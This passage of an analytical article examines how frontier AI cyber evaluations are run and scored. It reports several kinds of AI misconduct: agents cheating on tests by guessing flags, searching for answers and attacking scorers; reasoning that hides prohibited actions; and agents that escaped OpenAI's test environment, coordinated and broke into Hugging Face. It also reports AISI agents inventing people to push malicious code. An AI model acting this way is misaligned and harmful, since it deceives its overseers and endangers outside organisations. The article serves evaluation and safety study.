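Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped after classifying a bug as unexploitable, and it averaged 14 minutes and 54 model calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.7 tended to stop early, Wang and colleagues ran it below its highest reasoning setting, so the two models' runs also differed in reasoning level.

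A test meant to find the limit of a model's ability should tell the model to keep going when it quits, as ExploitBench's automatic nudges do, because an attacker can do the same. Quitting was sometimes correct, since many of the tasks probably have no solution. Judging which bugs are worth pursuing is also a skill, and one could argue that 7 is a fair score for a model that judges badly.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, used software that, in most tests, invited the model after each answer to improve it or try a substantially different approach. A separate model ended the run after three or more equivalent answers in a row, because an agent prompted to continue can use its whole budget repeating itself.

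### Time and tokens

ExploitGym's standard limit was two hours per task. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so Wang and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a limit of six hours. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau.

In the paper's two-hour runs, the seven models together solved 190 different tasks. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Mythos Preview presumably solved most of the extra 49, though on some of them a second try may have helped more than the extra time. GPT-5.5 never had a six-hour trial, so its score of 120 may understate its ability by a similar amount.

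Hours are an awkward unit for limits because how much a model can do in an hour depends on the speed of the company's servers. AISI usually sets limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A single run still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but running many tasks several times each is expensive.

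The budget also affects AISI's time horizons, which estimate the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models, at 80% success, at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, so anything longer is an extrapolation. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Estimates of how fast AI is improving at cyber attacks therefore depend partly on the token budget testers choose.

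Larger budgets have brought little benefit in some tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that extra tokens barely improved one model's performance on Cybench. Meta limited each attempt to 15 minutes because its successful runs typically ended well before then. These limits may have been fine for the models tested, as half an hour was for Opus 4.6, but it would be a mistake to keep the same limit for the next model.

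The simplest check is to plot the number of tasks solved against the token budget and see whether the curve has flattened. On AISI's 71 CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their test was lenient, since it counted a model as improving if the last doubling of its budget added more than about 0.3 percentage points. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens, although AISI had earlier found an older version still improving at that limit. A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because a poor scaffold can hold it back however many tokens it uses.

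### One attempt or many

ExploitGym gave each model one attempt per task, but many attackers can try again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 7% chance on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Meta counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, reasoning that real attackers have several opportunities. Its Code World Model solved 25% of Cybench by this measure. A model that solved 25% of the tasks per attempt on average would be considerably better, so the two kinds of percentage don't belong in the same ranking.

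Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, or about $224 per success, which many criminals could afford. Irregular argues that testers should treat such a challenge as practically solved despite the low success rate. Cost per success works best as a measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing. The 1.7% success rate would matter much more to a spy whose first failed attempt could alert a well-guarded target.

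Ten failures in ten attempts at a task are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

Models can also retry within a single run, and their scores can depend on whether they are told if each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. All their cyber runs included feedback, so they couldn't measure its effect on cyber scores. Feedback seems fair in a break-in test, because real attackers can usually see whether they have got in.

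### Tools and prompts

Wang and colleagues gave agents no specialist tools for analysing or exploiting vulnerabilities, and Meta gave its agents only a command line and Python. Both acknowledge that better tools might raise the scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cites earlier work in which a debugger and connection tools substantially helped agents find vulnerabilities.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Beam's autonomous offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded", based on a CTF suite. The testers used Mirror, a publicly available scaffold from Reflection that is not specially tuned for cybersecurity. The result shows how Beam performs in Mirror, but someone using Beam with a security scaffold might well exceed that bound.

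Prompts cause similar problems. Wang and colleagues point out that a single set of instructions may suit one model better than another. Meta tried a range of prompts in each test area and reported the best result. This guards against a poorly suited prompt, although the best of several noisy results will be slightly too high. It would be better to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

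### Does the capability belong to the model or the system?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate a small model's ability from that of the software around it. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted weaknesses and ran seven agents on it, all using a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The full pipeline also included parts the researchers had built by hand, including a search for suspicious code patterns and a collection of inputs designed to break the program. The pipeline found all nine weaknesses in about four minutes on a laptop.

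The researchers then removed the handcrafted parts. None of the inputs the model wrote itself made the program crash, so it found 0 of 9 weaknesses by crash verification. It cited the right line of source code for 2 of 9 and correctly named the type of weakness for only one. In the full pipeline, conventional techniques had found almost all the weaknesses, and the one discovery credited to the model's own reading duplicated another component's finding.

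Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the pipeline over five versions using these same nine weaknesses, so they don't present the perfect score as evidence about other software. The zero may also be a little harsh, because one of the weaknesses was a password written into the code. That wouldn't normally cause a crash, so no model could be expected to score 9 by that measure. The gap is still very large if 2 of 9 is used instead of zero.

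The scaffold matters for stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. They conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together.

That seems right as an account of what a test measures, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much the model adds, which can be a great deal. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Riegler and colleagues tested only one size of model in their pipeline and do not claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

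Testers can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by changing one at a time. If the scaffold finds the same weaknesses with a much weaker model, or with no model at all, the result is due to the scaffold. The 1.2-billion-parameter model is close to this case, and withholding it from attackers would have protected almost nobody. If the scaffold finds nothing with the weaker model and nine weaknesses with the stronger one, there is a good case for restricting the stronger model, even if the scaffold is elaborate.

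Riegler and colleagues regard a developer's own score as a lower bound on what its model can do, because someone else may always build a better scaffold. They want whoever assembles a system to be responsible for assessing the whole of it. They also concede that the best argument for restricting access to models is that developers can't predict what others will get out of them.

### Retraining a model to remove refusals

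Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further on examples they choose. Training on examples of compliance can stop it from refusing requests, and training on solved security tasks might also make it more skilled. The company that released the model can't prevent this or take the model back. The score of the model as released may therefore reflect obstacles that an attacker can remove.

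Meta did not fine-tune its Code World Model in this way before testing, because the company assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive evaluation would include this fine-tuning, and plans to do it in future.

Meta's assumption is weak for an open model because only one person needs the expertise to retrain it and publish the new version, which everybody else can then download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that explicitly counts fine-tuning as part of elicitation and matches the effort to the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about, so Meta's test was incomplete by that standard.

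Meta mainly concluded that Code World Model added little risk beyond that of the other open models. The lack of retraining is less of a problem for this comparison because it applied to all four models. If refusals lowered gpt-oss-120b's scores, removing them would raise the baseline and make Code World Model's scores less remarkable. But Code World Model might have gained more from retraining than the others. Settling this would require retraining and testing all four.

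Retraining a model to remove its refusals can make it less capable, so testers should also run the retrained version on ordinary programming tasks to check for this.

### Checking that the set-up can detect the ability

A model's failure on a test is informative only if the set-up would probably have revealed the ability if the model had it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses this with two probabilities: q₁, the chance that a test brings out the ability in a model that has it, and q₀, the chance that the test appears to do so in a model that lacks it. A model without the ability is then (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) times as likely to fail as a model with it.

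With a well-guarded flag, q₀ is close to zero. If q₁ is 90%, a model that lacks the ability is ten times as likely to fail as one that has it, so a failure is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If q₁ is 10%, the ratio is only 1.1, and a failure provides almost no evidence.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control for the whole set-up: a model they already know has the ability. If that model also fails, the set-up is at fault. If it succeeds, the tasks and tools work, at least for that model. A newer model may need different prompts or more time, so testers still need to read its failed runs even when the control succeeds.

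### The conditions to report with a score

AISI wants testers to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget. Readers also need to know the other conditions that affect the result. The table shows what to state, using GPT-5.5's main run on ExploitGym as an example.

| Condition | What to state | GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym |
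|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and any retraining | Version of 23 April 2026, on the "xhigh" reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and how often the model refused | Filters off; any refusals learned in training still possible |
| Scaffold and tools | Name, version and any specialist tools | Codex CLI 0.120.0; no specialist exploitation tools |
| Prompt and information | The full prompt, and what the agent knew about the bug | A shared prompt, a description and a triggering input, but not the fix |
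| Target | Which defences were on | Standard defences off |
| Network | What the agent could reach or look up | Software downloads from an approved list |
| Limits | Tokens, turns, time and money per attempt | Two hours; $34.55 per task on average |
| Attempts and feedback | Number of attempts, how they count, and what the agent learns from each | One attempt, in which the agent could try the target repeatedly |
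| How runs ended | Shares that hit a limit, refused or gave up | 36% ran out of time |

These conditions make a single score interpretable. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets and testing each generation of models over the same range. That is expensive for a university group, and AISI is working on ways to predict large-budget results from cheaper runs.

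## Finding and scoring attempts to cheat

An agent with a large budget and instructions to keep trying will sometimes reach the goal by breaking the rules. AISI calls it cheating when an agent seeks a shortcut to the goal by taking an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose the agent in the library example from the first section finds a flaw other than the planted one and uses it to read the flag. If the prompt only asked for the flag, this solution is unintended but permitted. If the agent looks up the answer online when the rules forbid it, or attacks the machine that runs the test, it has cheated. Whether an action counts as cheating can depend on the wording of the prompt, as it did when ExploitGym's agents switched bugs.

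In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), proposed a broader definition of cheating. They count any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers built it, if this makes the measurement less valid. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule. For example, CAISI's prompts for Cybench had no rule against looking up published solutions, but when a model did this, its score no longer measured hacking skill.

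CAISI's definition is better for deciding whether a score is valid, and AISI's is better for deciding whether a model follows rules. Badly written rules cause problems under either definition. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old CVE-Bench prompt that banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. After CAISI rewrote its prompts to state only the rules it meant to enforce, its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

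### AISI's study of five models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study of its own cyber evaluations, reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted them to. The rates in the table and the figure of 475 runs per model come from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The intervals are calculated from those figures and assume that the runs are independent.

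| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences between adjacent models in the table could easily be due to chance. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because repeated runs on one task tend to have the same outcome. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more.

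The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for answers. Models often tried several methods across an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run.

To find these attempts, AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the record of each run and label both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found. Because the monitor can miss some cheating, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. If it missed a fifth of the runs with cheating, for instance, the true rate for Mythos Preview would be nearer 10%. The examples people found are likely to be the more obvious ones, so the monitor may do worse on kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

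These rates count attempts, many of which fail, so they can't simply be subtracted from a model's score. CAISI's reviewers separately marked runs in which cheating led directly to the solution. In its older logs, this happened in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench. Attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison had tried to guess a Cybench flag without solving the task, some in most of their runs, and none guessed correctly.

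### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

AISI tried asking models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, which would be much less work. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than 50% of the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The answers therefore aren't enough to tell whether a model was concealing something or had misread the rules.

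The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes during a run, was not reliable either. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

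The remaining method is to read what the agent did. CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, then had people check the results and narrowed the criteria accordingly. It also gave the reviewer models the intended solution to each task. Without it, they often flagged legitimate solutions as shortcuts, especially on CTF tasks, where designers hide flags in many different ways. Designers without reference solutions, such as ExploitGym's, can't do this.

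AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. The Next Web reports this claim without the qualification, but AISI can't rule out cases that its reviewers missed. AISI warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve, and that pressure to publish quickly may leave evaluators too little time to check.

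### One set of runs, three time horizons

Evaluators who find cheating must also decide how to score it. That decision greatly affected the result when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning, with some in cybersecurity.

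METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR scores models and checks for cheating. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. Software and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Several people review each flagged run before METR decides how to score it.

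METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It published an estimate under each of three scoring rules:

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

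METR does not consider any of these three estimates robust. They all depend on which runs its reviewers identified as cheating, and they differ so much that the scoring rule affects the result more than the model's honest work does. Discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the model must have cheated in every usable run on them. The two higher estimates are well above 16 hours, and METR does not think its tasks can give reliable measurements beyond that point.

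Some arithmetic shows why a few long tasks have so much influence. A curve of the kind METR fits can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Imagine a model that completes 95% of one-hour tasks. If it also completes 70% of 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 49 hours. If it completes 80% of them, the answer is about 190 hours, and at 85% it is about 850. Changing the scores of a handful of runs on the longest tasks can therefore multiply the estimate several times.

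A plain success rate is much less sensitive to how flagged runs are scored. Even if every GPT-5.4 run that AISI flagged had captured the flag, counting those runs as successes instead of failures would raise the model's success rate by at most 14.1 percentage points.

METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. The judgment may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own scores, which an outside evaluation would ideally check.

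METR's November update to its suite added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated.

### What each scoring rule assumes

For a capability estimate, the tester wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. Suppose that in n runs it succeeded honestly s times and reached the goal by cheating c times. Let q be the share of those c runs in which it would have succeeded honestly. The success rate the tester wants is then

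(s + qc) / n

Each scoring rule assumes a value for q, the unknown share of cheating runs in which the model would have succeeded without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that q is 0, and counting it as success assumes that q is 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives a score of s/(n − c), where s is the number of successes without cheating, n is the total number of runs and c is the number of cheating runs. This assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in its cheating runs as it did in the others.

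If a model has 40 honest successes and 20 successes by cheating in 100 runs, its score is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 60% when it counts as success and 50% when those runs are discarded. If the model mostly cheated on tasks that were too hard for it, q, the share of cheated runs it would have solved honestly, might be 10%, and the true rate would be 42%. In that case, counting cheating as failure comes closest, and discarding gives a figure 8 points too high. If the model took shortcuts on tasks it could easily have solved, q would be high, and counting cheating as failure would understate its ability.

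Counting runs with cheating as failures seems the best default for estimating capability, because it is meant to credit only solutions reached without cheating. The resulting score is still not a guaranteed minimum, since any cheating that reviewers miss counts as a success. The rule can also be too harsh if testers fail every run that contains an attempt to cheat, because an agent might try a shortcut, get nowhere and then solve the task properly. CAISI separately flags cheating that produced the solution, which lets testers credit runs where the shortcut failed.

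When the estimate will decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a figure that is too low can lead the developer to omit safeguards the model needs. In such cases, the tester should publish the results under all three rules. If the results fall on different sides of the threshold, the sensible next step is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, which would replace the guess about q with a measurement. This takes money and time, and METR's normal evaluations already take at least one to two weeks.

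Crediting loopholes can also make comparisons between models unfair because, as CAISI's *Background* points out, it penalises models that keep to the intent of the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's place in the ranking depended on whether loopholes were credited. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours, without that credit, put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, whereas 270 hours, with the credit, would have put it far ahead of both.

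Discarding runs in which a model cheated is particularly risky when comparing models. A model that cheats on every hard task would be scored only on the easy ones, which would raise its average. Testers who discard runs should compare models only on tasks where every model still has honest runs.

CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. This is reasonable because the two rules give nearly the same score when few runs involve cheating. But a model that rarely cheats overall can still cheat on most of the hardest tasks, so testers should check how the cheating is distributed across tasks before deciding that it is rare.

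### Is successful cheating evidence of capability?

Real attackers have no rules to follow, so it can seem odd to fail a model for breaking them. A model that defeats the software that scores it has shown a skill close to the one a cyber evaluation is meant to measure. On this view, a demonstration of ability earns no credit under METR's failure rule.

The counterargument is that cheating shows a different skill from the one the task measures. Finding a published solution shows that the model can search, which won't help against a target whose weaknesses nobody has written about. Even breaking into the scoring software is little evidence that the model could have exploited the bug in the task, and nobody has rated how hard that break-in was.

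The reply is especially strong for time horizons. METR rates a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, usually under the same instructions as the model. If the model finds the answer to a ten-hour task in hidden files, counting the run as a success credits it with ten hours of work it didn't do. This is a good reason to distrust the 270-hour figure, even apart from the extrapolation.

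But a tester who only records a zero loses useful information. If a model breaks through a real security barrier to cheat, experts should assess that separately from the benchmark score, because a developer deciding on safeguards would want to know about it. Cheating by looking up an answer doesn't need a separate assessment.

### Impossible and broken tasks

AISI's most serious case happened on a task it had accidentally misconfigured so that no honest solution existed. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert, and this was one of the episodes that reached outside the test environment. The impossible task may have provoked this behavior, but one case can't show how the same model would have behaved on a working version.

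Several groups have deliberately made tasks impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the task. No correct program can pass, so any pass is evidence of cheating, and no judge is needed to detect it. According to CAISI's summary, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

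The two studies counted different things, which may explain why that last finding appears to conflict with AISI's. ImpossibleBench counts a model as cheating only if it passes the altered tests, and a more capable model is better at making a shortcut work. AISI counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. CAISI's Cybench logs fit this explanation, since only o3 and GPT-5, the newer and more capable models in that comparison, managed to solve tasks by finding answers online.

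Deliberately impossible tasks can be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that uses ImpossibleBench, left out 54 of 348 tasks in one set and 66 of 348 in another because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Broken tests are harder to pass even by cheating, so keeping these tasks would probably have made the models look more honest.

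Even when a task is solvable, its difficulty also seems to affect whether models try to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks and found that more models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. It identified those tasks by how much the scores varied. Scores would vary little on a task that every model failed, so this result is better evidence about borderline tasks than about ones no model can solve.

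Models also cheat when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found that agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The rate is far above AISI's, presumably because every task contained a shortcut. Fixing impossible tasks would therefore remove one likely cause of cheating, but some cheating would remain.

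These studies all used programming or machine-learning tasks. For cyber evaluations, a tester could take tasks with known solutions, secretly make a random half of them unsolvable, and compare how often the same models try to cheat on each half. The result would matter for benchmarks like ExploitGym, which estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks have no solution. If impossible tasks provoke cheating, some of the cheating on that benchmark comes from its design, and the rate would be a poor guide to how the models behave on ordinary work.

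Testers can already look for tasks on which many models cheat in the same way, which suggests a fault in the task. In CAISI's CVE-Bench runs, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. CAISI planned to adopt a revised version of the benchmark that closes such loopholes.

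## Keeping a test environment from being relied on as containment

Cheating usually makes only the score unreliable, but an agent that looks for a shortcut outside the test can also affect people not involved in the evaluation. This happened in July 2026 in tests run by OpenAI and by AISI, for quite different reasons.

### What a benchmark's containers are for

Wang and colleagues packaged ExploitGym in containers to make its runs repeatable, and put the flag where an agent can't reach it without an exploit. Relying on this setup to contain an agent would require a much stronger guarantee.

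A good enough agent is supposed to get through the barrier in front of the flag, so that barrier only has to stop agents that haven't solved the task. Containment still has to hold after an agent gets through and has shown it can break into systems.

Containment also has to cover much more than the target. The agent runs on host machines, downloads software from a server, and may share both with thousands of other agents. The benchmark doesn't include this infrastructure, so whoever runs the test has to supply and secure it.

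A research model tested without misuse filters may also lack the instructions and software that surround it in a commercial product. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the scaffold and standing instructions from one of OpenAI's products cut the rate by a factor of up to 100 or more. (OpenAI's blog post names the product as ChatGPT and its technical report names it as Codex, so the exact set-up is unclear.) A model stripped down for a capability test therefore needs stronger containment than the same model in a commercial product.

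The evaluator also has to choose the containment before knowing how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to find out. The safe assumption is that the model will do better than its predecessor, perhaps by a lot.

### OpenAI's ExploitGym run

The first signs of trouble appeared two months before the attack, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

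On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI investigated, made repairs, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day agents had access to the internet again.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems, ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

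OpenAI (2026) first said that its models had also taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a more cautious description of what they took, as five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. The caution seems right, because ExploitGym has no reference exploits for most of its tasks and it isn't clear whose solutions these were.

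METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

Within hours, the agents had flags, because they had worked out from the benchmark's public code how it generates them. But they had also read in the paper that a judge checks whether the agent used the intended bug, and they expected to fail that check. They spent days attacking another company to get around it, although OpenAI's internal version of the scorer had no such check.

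ExploitGym's flags were predictable, at least with the default setting that METR describes, even though they appeared well protected. If OpenAI used the same scorer for its published results, those results count captured flags and are not comparable with the successes that Wang and colleagues report.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face went public first. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

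| Date (2026) | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own, and it had been testing them on a cyber benchmark |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The pre-release model was an internal prototype; agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated through a message board |
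| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, including the earlier warning signs |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood | Their findings on the agents' behaviour and reasoning |

OpenAI's first statement, in July, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This was accurate about the 19 July alert but left out the earlier ones, so anyone who read only that statement would have thought the problem was a few days old. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

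The outside investigation was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence on motive is the best available, but they did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs would work.

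### ExploitGym was not the sandbox that failed

The agents escaped from OpenAI's research environment, not from ExploitGym, as is often mistakenly said. ExploitGym is a collection of tasks, with targets to attack and a scorer. OpenAI's environment included the sandboxes in which the agents worked, the network around them and the service that supplied their software. OpenAI says in its report that it controlled the network boundary separately from the containers, and set the rules by weighing security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it.

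ExploitGym is easy to confuse with the infrastructure it runs on, because it has containers of its own. OpenAI's update of 28 July even calls OpenAI's installation "the ExploitGym evaluation environment". This confusion leads to bad decisions. A laboratory that replaced ExploitGym with another hard benchmark on the same infrastructure would have been exposed to much the same risk.

One agent, searching for ExploitGym solutions, found a CyberGym application on Modal, a cloud platform, and took control of it. Agents later used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop* described it as infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. That description is confusing because it could suggest that the Berkeley team had been running the application.

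Nothing public shows that Jingxuan He's team set up this copy of CyberGym. The application belonged to a Modal customer, whom neither company has named, and Modal says the customer had left it open to anybody on the internet. Modal's platform was not compromised. He, a Berkeley co-author of ExploitGym, said many copies of CyberGym exist because developers install it to test their own systems. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that he did not know who had set up this one. His remark suggests that nobody on the team did, but he did not quite say so.

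### AISI's incident, in which no agent escaped

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything to reach it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

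Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would overstep elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used.

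AISI lists several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the rules. That is only part of the explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment soon enough.

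AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems, so checking only whether the sandbox had held would have revealed no problem. Testers therefore have to check what the agent can reach with the access it already has, as well as whether it can get more.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Irregular was also involved in an incident that summer. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described the incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

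### Who answers for what

The people who can change a part of the set-up or switch it off should be responsible for it.

| Role | Who it was in the Hugging Face incident | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark designer | The academic authors of ExploitGym | Sound tasks, a flag that agents can't predict, and a clear warning about what the containers do not contain |
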